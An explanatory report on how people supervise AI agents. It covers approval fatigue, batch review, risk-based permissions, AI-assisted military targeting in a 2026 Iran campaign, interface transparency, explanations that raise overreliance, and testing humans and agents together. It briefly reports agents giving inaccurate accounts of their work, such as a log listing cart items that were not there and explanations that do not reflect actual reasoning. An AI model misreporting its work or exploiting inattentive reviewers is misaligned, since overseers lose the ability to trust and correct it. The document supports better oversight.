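If an agent requests approval 100 times a day and each request takes two minutes to review, a manager spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on reviews. A busy manager may cut that to ten seconds each, or about 17 minutes in all. If one request in 500 is harmful, a manager who approved everything unread would do no harm on about four days out of five, and would learn to treat the requests as a formality.

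*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even an attentive user can find a request hard to judge, because it comes in the middle of a longer plan and the user needs to know what the agent has already done and what it is due to do next. People are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before they have formed their own view.

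### Supervision with the power to stop

A supervisor who watches an agent and can intervene, as in missile defense, does not slow the agent down but may react too late. If the agent acts every two seconds and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to recognize trouble, the agent will take 15 more actions before the supervisor can stop it, and stopping it will not reverse them.

Attention is the weak point in human oversight of agents. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs them. In AISI's July incident, security staff took three days to notice what the agent was doing.

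How much authority an agent should have also depends on the setting. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defense to ground operations and cities. An operator can often tell at a glance whether a fast object heading for a ship is a threat, but can't judge a person standing in a street as quickly.

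The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It is right to separate them, because an agent may have a working stop button but nobody watching closely enough to press it.

### Review in batches

A person can also review an agent's work at intervals, such as by checking the day's 100 invoices in the afternoon. The reviewer can set aside time and compare items, so that ten changes to bank details stand out where one might not. If the agent waits for the review before paying the invoices, the review serves as a delayed approval step; otherwise, the reviewer can only detect bad payments after they have been made.

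Reviewers with large batches are likely to check only a sample. If 3 invoices in a batch of 100 are faulty and the reviewer picks 10 at random, there is a 73 percent chance that the sample contains none of the faulty ones. Sampling can reveal over several weeks that an agent is getting worse, but it gives little protection to any one payment.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who came back to an agent's work after doing something else. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, on three tasks at once. Most wanted to leave it running and return later, but found its record of steps long and repetitive. One said that if he missed the moment to check, it was hard to go back.

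Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 16 wrong. They did worst on a question about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, getting 10 of 12 attempts wrong. In one attempt to order a pizza, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

The researchers then tried other ways of presenting finished work. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster, but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Each study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, the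 results suggest that organizations shouldn't judge a supervision arrangement by how quickly or comfortably people get through the work.

### Permission limited by risk and reversibility

Magentic-UI asks for approval before taking an action it cannot reverse, such as a payment, and carries out many other actions without asking. This lets the person focus on the cases that most need attention. If only 5 of the 100 daily requests in the earlier example needed permission, the manager could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes.

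An organization can add limits that do not depend on human attention. The Singapore Consensus includes the principle of "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a bad payment, even when its supervisor is tired.

Actions are hard to sort by risk. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but the agent may later put its contents in an email. If the agent decides which actions are risky, it may misjudge one and skip the check that would have caught the mistake, so the organization should define the list of risky actions in software that the agent cannot change.

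Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some choices had a large effect on the answer even though they had not seemed important enough to interrupt the user. For example, an agent that asks to buy tickets may have made a wrong assumption about the date 20 steps earlier. The person approving the purchase needs to see that assumption as well as the price.

With those precautions, requiring approval only for riskier actions is the most sensible starting point for routine civilian work, provided someone reviews a sample of the actions taken without approval to check that none of them should have required it. This approach is harder to apply to decisions about force, because every strike is irreversible and would still need approval under a rule based on reversibility.

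### Whether agents push people out of supervision

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is not specific to any one arrangement. People need skill at the task and up-to-date knowledge of the situation to supervise an agent, and they lose both as they hand over more of the work. In 1983, the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval of an agent's work could make later models worse, because developers commonly train models on people's feedback.

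*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers some support, based on interviews with 17 experienced programmers, 12 of whom used coding agents daily for their jobs. Some took a passed test as a guarantee that code was correct, the same shortcut that lets silent failures go undetected in *Looks Fine to Me*. Some also assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. The programmers wanted oversight to be efficient and accepted that it would not be perfect.

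But the same interviews supply the best reply to the argument about tired people clicking "approve", which overlooks that the programmers did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. They configured what it could do before giving it a task, and they worked out a plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result, but the earlier work would still protect them if their attention lapsed later.

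Another reply is that imperfect supervisors may still be worth having. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with human help outperformed agents working alone. But these results do not address rare and serious failures, against which a tired or unpractised supervisor is a poor safeguard.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also too weak to support the argument. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about other uses of AI, including an essay-writing study they call initial evidence. Much of what they report about supervising coding agents comes from the 17 interviews, and Passi is an author of both papers. Most of the programmers interviewed worked at the same company as the interviewers, and interviews at one point in time cannot show whether anyone's skills declined.

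Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support human supervision rather than abandon it, for example by rotating supervisors and helping them keep up their own skills. Their case is strongest against a company that adds an approval button to a fast agent and does nothing else to help the person supervising it.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The 2026 campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury) put these arrangements under far more pressure. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as ten times as many as staff could process before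 Maven.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. In June the Pentagon said in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets struck within 96 hours.

The level of automation differed by stage. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools synthesized intelligence, helped prioritize targets and built strike packages. In The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*, an unnamed source familiar with the military's use of Claude said that humans, not Claude, decide which targets to strike. If both accounts are right, a person made the final choice, but the software had already moved from analysis to recommendation, the point at which Onnasch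 and colleagues found that losses became most likely.

How much a person can add at that point depends on how long they have to review. The review times below are illustrative and do not describe what Central Command did.

| Checking time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers working 24 hours without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | About 21 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | About 7 |
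| 2 minutes | 33 | Under 2 |

The 30-minute check would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Maven has more than 50,000 users, and although not all are qualified to check a target, the Pentagon could probably have found 63 who were. The number of targets alone therefore does not prove that the checks were superficial.

The danger is greatest if a headquarters speeds up its software without adding reviewers. At the old rate of about 100 targets a day, two reviewers working around the clock could spend 29 minutes on each. At 1,000 a day, they would have less than three minutes.

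Adding reviewers allows more targets to be checked at once, but a 30-minute check still takes 30 minutes. Stanley said that the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If those seconds covered everything from finding a target to approving the strike, they left no time for a careful check. But he did not say when the timelines began or ended, and elsewhere in the same statement he said that the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours".

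Staff may also have checked many targets before the war began, which would have eased the pressure on the first day, but a building's use could have changed since the check. Reviewers are likely to get even less time in future. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described software meant to speed up the commander's choices as well.

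### Whether approval amounts to control

Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to be the one listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

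Human Rights Watch, one of those groups, had already proposed a standard in June. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for military systems to operate at a speed and scale within "the cognitive capacities of users". This is a better test than whether a human is present, because it accounts for what the human can do. To apply it, an armed force would have to measure how long a reviewer needs to check a target properly, then cap the number of targets per reviewer.

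The Pentagon says publicly that AI supports human judgment and that the military needs AI to stay ahead. Stanley told Congress that the Maven team builds tools that "amplify human judgment". His statement mentions no approval step or minimum review time. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in April that AI offers an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

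Members of Congress had trouble finding out more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. He may well be right, and so may the witnesses, because a person can make every final decision and still lack the time or information to reject a bad recommendation.

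Several bills would require human control, but few address that gap. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. That wording makes quite different arrangements interchangeable. The bill's other main requirement, that commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, is more concrete.

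Just Security found that most of the Senate's proposals also require some form of human control, but that none specifies how much time or information an operator needs. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for review. Like other forms of permission by risk, this can miss silent failures because they do not look uncertain.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons focuses on weapons that select and engage targets, so recommendations from systems like Maven have received less attention. A House proposal would change that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

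### The Minab school strike

Early in the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from more than 165 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. Common Dreams cites a *New York Times* report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The Pioneer's *Top US officials to testify on Iran war* described it as the likely cause and said the data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later reporting, which Just Security summarizes, indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about the outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation by mid-2026.

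AI's role in the strike is unconfirmed. The military used Claude on the first day of the campaign, and Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions speculation that Claude played a part in the attack. The article also cites technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility than Claude. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Just Security notes that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

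If the reports about old data are right, the failure began at the information stage, before anyone had a recommendation to approve. A reviewer could have caught it only by seeing how old the data was or looking at a recent image. Even the House bill's check against a non-AI source might not have helped, because the reviewer could have consulted the same outdated record.

The reported warnings point to a different fault, in who had the authority to proceed despite them. Even if the software made no errors, it could have made this problem worse by adding targets faster than staff could resolve doubts about them. Investigators could settle much of this by publishing how the school got on the target list and what information the person who approved the strike could see.

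## Designing the interface and training so that trust follows reliability

A person can reject an agent's bad recommendation only if they can tell it from a good one, using what the screen shows or what they already know. Interface designers can improve what the screen shows, and trainers can improve what people know. Both can easily raise or lower overall trust in the agent, but this may only replace underreliance with overreliance, or the reverse. It is harder to help people tell the agent's good advice from its bad.

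### The Army's transparency model

In 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a guide to what an agent should show its operator. The model is based on a theory that people keep track of a situation by perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. In the model, an operator needs the same kinds of knowledge about the agent.

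At level 1 the agent shows its goal, status and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, such as the constraints it faced and the options it compared. Level 3 adds its predictions, including the chance of success and the main uncertainties. An agent planning a harbor search might display "Send boat 2" at level 1, add "Boat 2 is the fastest and has a night camera" at level 2, and "Arrival in nine minutes, but fog could slow it" at level 3.

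Knowing an agent's reasoning helps most when conditions change. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, takes an example from a similar model. An operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over if someone compromises the sensors. If the operator sees only the robot's conclusion, they may not realize anything is wrong.

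Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

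| What the agent showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first two columns of figures follow Bhaskara's account of the experiment, and the last combines them using the ratio of five right plans to three wrong ones. Accepting every plan would have been correct 62.5 percent of the time. With the fuller displays, participants did not report a higher workload or take longer to decide.

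Two features of the experiment made the displays easier to use well. Participants received intelligence reports and the commander's intent, which they could check the plan against. The information about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, even when the plan was wrong. That accuracy isn't guaranteed with agents built on language models. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that these agents' explanations may not reflect how they reached an answer.

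### Whether later studies agree

Later studies give more consistent support for showing the agent's reasoning than for showing its uncertainty. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that uncertainty information again improved decisions in a second experiment on unmanned vehicles, although it did not clearly raise trust. The same information brought no clear benefit in experiments with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad. Chen helped develop the model and co-wrote the Mercado study, so results from other groups are stronger evidence.

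More information can also make decisions worse. In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people accepted fewer wrong route changes when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog. The improvement disappeared when the display also gave the time of the fog report. The experimenters thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. An operator who knows how old a report is still has to judge whether its age matters.

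In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75 percent of the time. A basic display showed how heavily the software weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A detailed display also showed how it had scored each vehicle. Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the detailed display raised acceptance of right advice from 85 to 91 percent but hardly changed rejection of wrong advice (72 and 73 percent). Decisions were about a second faster.

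Overall accuracy in that group was therefore about 82 percent with the basic display and 87 percent with the detailed one. The same students had averaged 84 percent on practice missions without advice. The advice seems to have helped only with the detailed display, although practice may explain some of the gain.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments. Detailed displays led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster and report a lower workload. The displays did not lead people to reject incorrect advice more often, and they made people more inclined to agree with advice in general.

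The agent's reliability may explain why rejections improved in the study by Mercado and colleagues but not in the pooled analysis. Their agent was wrong in 37.5 percent of missions, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the two newest Australian studies. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) varied reliability directly. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but not from the more reliable software. People may examine an agent's reasoning closely only when they expect mistakes. If so, a detailed display protects least against the rare errors of a reliable agent.

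Letting people request more detail did not solve this problem. In the two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), participants chose the detailed display on 41 percent of missions, mostly those they thought were difficult, and were no more accurate as a result. Some never chose it. People who don't suspect an error can't be relied on to request more detail about it.

### Displaying confidence

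A confidence display should help people decide where to focus their attention. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and the labels were accurate.

The students did respond to the labels. They rejected 74 percent of the software's wrong advice when it was labeled somewhat confident, compared with 64 percent when it was labeled highly confident. But they also accepted less of its correct advice at the lower confidence level, 87 percent compared with 91 percent. Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than those who did not.

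On advice marked "highly confident", the students were right about 88 percent of the time, and accepting all of it would have raised that only to 90. Each mission also had its own 25-second limit, so they couldn't use time saved on an easy mission for a hard one. A clerk with one afternoon to get through 100 invoices can shift time from easy invoices to hard ones, so a reliable confidence rating may help her more than it helped the students.

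People can adopt a bad rule for using a confidence rating even when the rating is accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft, with a continuously updated confidence level. These pilots showed less automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. A label such as "Low confidence: check the wing temperature" would have given them something better to do than automatically reject the advice.

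Trials with language models have also had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, others saw the uncertain words in an answer highlighted, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but none generally made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people were more confident after relying on the AI badly.

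### Why explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

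Research on language models has found the same pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a 301-person study by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw ChatGPT's explanations did worse on the questions ChatGPT got wrong.

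One reason is that an explanation usually repeats the error it should expose. An agent that misreads an invoice total as $1,800 instead of $8,100 will explain that $1,800 is within the approved budget. The reasoning is sound, so a clerk can find the mistake only by opening the invoice, and a clear explanation makes that effort seem unnecessary. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* adds that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

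A gain in average accuracy can hide an increase in harm. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Accepting more right answers adds 4 points to overall accuracy and accepting more wrong ones subtracts 1, for a net gain of 3 points. But if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good.

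Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were about equally confident in their decisions and rated their own reliance similarly whether they saw no explanation or either of two kinds. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with an AI to answer questions, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question, which people could check, increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 percent. The invoice agent's explanation would be similarly useful if it showed the total from the scanned invoice beside the number the agent had used.

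### Records that a person can check

A full list of an agent's steps does little to help a reviewer who does not know which step matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's requirements, fewer with one built on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. A flowchart can make a process look sensible without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly. Only 12 people took part, so the ranking is tentative.

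Records also tend to leave out what the agent failed to do. One task in the study was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and in most failed attempts the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant recipes. A reviewer reading a list of completed steps would have had to notice that scrolling was missing.

A checkable record therefore lists each requirement with its evidence beside it, in a form the reviewer can inspect in seconds. For the recipe task, it would show how much of the site the agent had read, what the agent had assumed, and what it had looked for but not found. Facts such as the number of items in a shopping cart should come directly from the website or database because the agent's own account may be wrong.

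Links to sources help only if people open them and the sources support the claim. In the experiment on explanations summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, citations were associated with less overreliance. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when their support is weak. Showing the supporting sentence beside each claim would save readers from searching the source for it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for academic questions that similarly connects claims to evidence.

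### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before the agent's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others had to click to request it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

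An organization that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may therefore reject the design that best prevents errors. But users have some reason to dislike these designs, because they take time on every case, including the many the agent gets right.

People who make their own judgment first can still be swayed by a persuasive explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. Average confidence was 3.66 after their own answer, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation, but the explanation did not improve accuracy. Since the explanation always came last, some of the increase may have come from seeing the question a third time.

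Each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer was also associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. A judge-first design may therefore protect experts from bad advice but make confident beginners harder to correct.

A person can complete a compulsory review step without forming a view of the agent's work, so such a step is not the same as a judge-first design. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to spend about 15 minutes with a research agent that stopped for approval at several points. Afterwards, 35 percent gave a high rating when asked how much they trusted its summaries without further checking, and those who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. These ratings do not show whether anyone skipped a check.

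Judging first is also harder when an agent has done hours of work, because repeating the work would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Reviewers can instead write down what they expect before opening the result. Before reading an agent's budget forecast, a manager might note that travel costs should be between $40,000 and $60,000 and that the forecast must include the new office. If the forecast lists $140,000 for travel, her own estimate gives her a reason to investigate. The experiments above did not test this version, so an organization should try it on work with known errors before relying on it.

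### A design case: the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a turn. It acts without the pilot's approval, since an unconscious pilot could not give it.

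The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override the system.

Waiting until almost the last moment keeps needless interventions rare. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so one who has not probably needs help. Intervening earlier would leave a larger margin but would also interrupt pilots who were deliberately flying low. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions came last because the system could not save anyone if pilots switched it off.

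Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Most accepted and trusted Auto-GCAS, while keeping what the researchers called a healthy skepticism. Cases where it had saved an aircraft strengthened their trust, and needless interventions had not damaged its reputation. The researchers were concerned, however, that a symbol on the pilot's display showing that an intervention was approaching might change how pilots flew. For example, a pilot might use it to judge how low it was safe to go.

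The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, which is stronger evidence of its value than any trust rating. The interviews are weaker evidence about reliance because they recorded what pilots said, not whether they flew differently.

Most agents have a harder task than the Air Force system, which performs one maneuver lasting a few seconds to avoid terrain. Terrain does not move or try to deceive the aircraft, engineers can test the system against a map, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. An agent that recommends targets or suppliers has no equivalent of the last safe moment to act, and people may disagree about whether its recommendation was right. The closest civilian parallel is a similarly narrow safeguard, such as software that blocks a payment only when the account number differs from the one the supplier has confirmed. Its designers could follow the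 Air Force's example by counting needless blocks as carefully as prevented frauds.

### Training on failures

People check an agent's advice more after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still did not check all of it. Those who followed the aid when it was wrong tended to have checked the least.

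The group was small. More checking helps trainees only if they know which check would expose the failure, as with the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Trainers need to plant agent errors in exercises because trainees are unlikely to see any by chance. If an agent is wrong once in 200 cases, a trainee who handles 40 cases has an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors. Planting an error in every fourth case gives more practice but may teach trainees to expect far too many. One solution is to tell them that the exercise exaggerates the error rate, then finish with a longer session at a realistic rate.

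People also need practice with feedback to benefit from a better display. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), students learned after every mission whether they and the software had been right. During the first 50 missions, students with the detailed display did no better than those with the basic one. By the third set of 50, those with the detailed display were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong. Each group had only about 30 people, but the results suggest that a short demonstration can miss the benefits of a useful display.

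Daily work rarely provides feedback this quickly. A clerk who approves a faulty invoice may not hear about it for months, if ever. Supervisors can add a few test invoices with known answers to the ordinary workload and tell the clerk the result the same day, provided someone removes the false ones before they are paid.

Trainers can also teach people where an agent fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how an AI performed on particular groups of cases in tasks such as classifying satellite images. These descriptions could make the human and AI more accurate together by helping people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong. An organization that has tested its agent under different conditions can use the results to teach this. A specific description, such as "It gets 58 percent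 of vehicles right in cloudy images", is more useful than "AI can make mistakes". The lesson needs revising whenever the supplier changes the model.

### AI literacy courses

Armed forces are also teaching staff about AI in general. In May 2026, David Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, said every airman would receive training in basic "AI literacy". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reported that it was unclear when the training would begin. The Air Force also plans courses to prepare its workforce to use AI.

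Such courses can help people who do not know what a tool is for or what the rules allow. Not knowing these things was an obstacle when GenAI.mil opened. The courses seem less likely to improve decisions about when to follow an agent. Familiarity with AI did not clearly affect who followed wrong advice in the West Point comparison or who caught silent failures in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The Air Force has not published evidence that its planned course will change how airmen rely on agents, and completion figures would not show whether it does. An airman might pass a quiz on how language models work and still approve an agent's faulty maintenance schedule. A more relevant exercise would give maintenance staff ten schedules from the agent they will use, some with realistic errors, and have an experienced mechanic explain what they missed. The simulations that Frank Kendall recommended for pilots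 could serve the same purpose if they include failures as well as successful flights.

### Redesigning a recommendation screen

Suppose an agent recommends routes for supply convoys, and a logistics officer approves or changes each one. The current screen shows a route, a confidence score and a vague reason, above a large "Approve" button. The screen would look the same if the agent's data left out a damaged bridge. The redesign below is hypothetical.

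| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Shows the recommendation | Shows the map and orders, and asks the officer to mark any route she would rule out |
| Plan | "Take Route B" | "Take Route B to deliver fuel to Post 4 by 16:00" |
| Reasons | "Best balance of speed and safety" | "Route A is flooded (image attached). The bridge on Route B can carry 40 tonnes, and the heaviest truck weighs 38" |
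| Missing information | Nothing | "The bridge survey is 9 days old. Surveys expire after 7 days" |
| Prediction | "94% confident" | "Arrival between 15:20 and 15:50, or about 17:00 if the bridge is closed" |
| Test record | Nothing | "With an expired bridge survey, 13 of 20 recommended routes were passable" |
| Choices | Large "Approve" button | Equal buttons to approve, choose another route or request a new survey |

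The officer can now compare the truck's weight with the bridge's limit and look at the flood herself. The 94 percent score might have been correct across all routes, but it did not show that the agent was weaker when survey data was old. The new figure is rough, because 13 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 85 percent, but it is enough to justify calling the engineers.

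The convoy experiment in Bhaskara's review is a reason to be careful with the survey date, so the new screen compares the date with a limit and offers a way to resolve the doubt. The officer does not have to interpret the date unaided. Ordinary software should take the date from the survey database, because an agent that has misread the survey might also misreport its age.

The fuller screen will take longer to use. If each decision takes 90 seconds instead of 15, an officer who handles 20 routes a day will spend an extra 25 minutes on them. To save time, she could mark the map first only on routes with missing information and on a random sample of the others, in case some failures are silent.

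In an emergency, the officer may have only 20 seconds. The researchers who developed the Army's model suggested that an operator under time pressure might need only the proposed action and its predicted result, but nobody had tested this when Bhaskara reviewed the evidence in 2017. For this convoy, that screen would omit the expired survey unless the designer made an exception. A sensible emergency screen would show the route, the arrival time and the warning about the bridge, and officers should practice with it before they need it.

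## Testing the person and the agent together

The redesigned convoy screen might help the logistics officer reject impassable routes, or it might only slow her down. To find out, the unit needs a trial in which people like her work with the agent on cases where the testers already know the right answers. Testing the agent alone cannot show whether the screen helps her, and neither can asking her whether she likes it.

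### Choosing people and comparisons

Suppose a unit wants to field an agent that labels vehicles in aerial images as military or civilian. The testers should recruit analysts who will use it, including weak and reluctant ones, and give them the same training the unit plans to give everyone. Analysts who helped develop the agent should not take part, because they know too well how it behaves. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of the silent failures that beginners did, so a trial with only the best analysts would make the system look safer than it is.

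The testers need to measure how well the analysts do alone, how well the agent does alone, and how well they do together. They have to compare the joint result with the analysts' result to tell whether the agent helps the analysts, and with the agent's result to tell whether the analysts improve on the agent.

An analyst who sees an image twice may remember it, so testers can split the images into two sets. Half the analysts work alone on set A and with the agent on set B, and the other half do the reverse. Testers should also vary whether analysts start alone or with the agent, because if everyone works alone first, practice could explain any later improvement.

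Dissanayake and colleagues rotated their tasks and conditions in a similar way, but some of their silent failures were still far easier to find than others. A six-person pilot had not shown this. The results of a trial with many cases of each kind depend less on how hard any one case is.

Asking analysts for their own answer before showing them the agent's label shows whether the agent's advice changed their answer. But asking first may itself reduce overreliance, as it did in the experiment on meal ingredients. If the real screen will show the label immediately, at least some analysts in the trial should see it immediately too.

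### Planting errors and varying the pace

The best errors to plant are ones the agent made when testers tried it alone. They should include silent failures, such as when the agent labels a military truck under a tarpaulin "civilian" with high confidence. Testers also need some correct labels that look wrong, such as a school bus inside an army camp. Otherwise the test would overrate the judgment of an analyst who rejected every label that looked wrong.

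If the agent mislabels 2 percent of images, 30 analysts who each see 100 images will see only 60 errors in total. As in training, testers can plant more errors, but they should also run a session at the agent's actual error rate and report its results separately.

Testers should also vary the pace. They might give analysts 60 seconds for some images, 20 for others and 5 for the rest, assigning the limits at random so that people do not save the hard images for the slow rounds. The fastest pace should match what the unit expects in a crisis, with radio messages to answer at the same time if that is part of the job. Averaging the results across all three limits could hide a sharp drop in performance at five seconds.

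### Measuring outcomes, reliance and trust

Testers should write down which results would count as success before the trial begins. They need separate measures of outcomes, reliance and trust because each misses something the others can show.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Share of final labels right, harm from the wrong ones, time per image | Why people made the errors |
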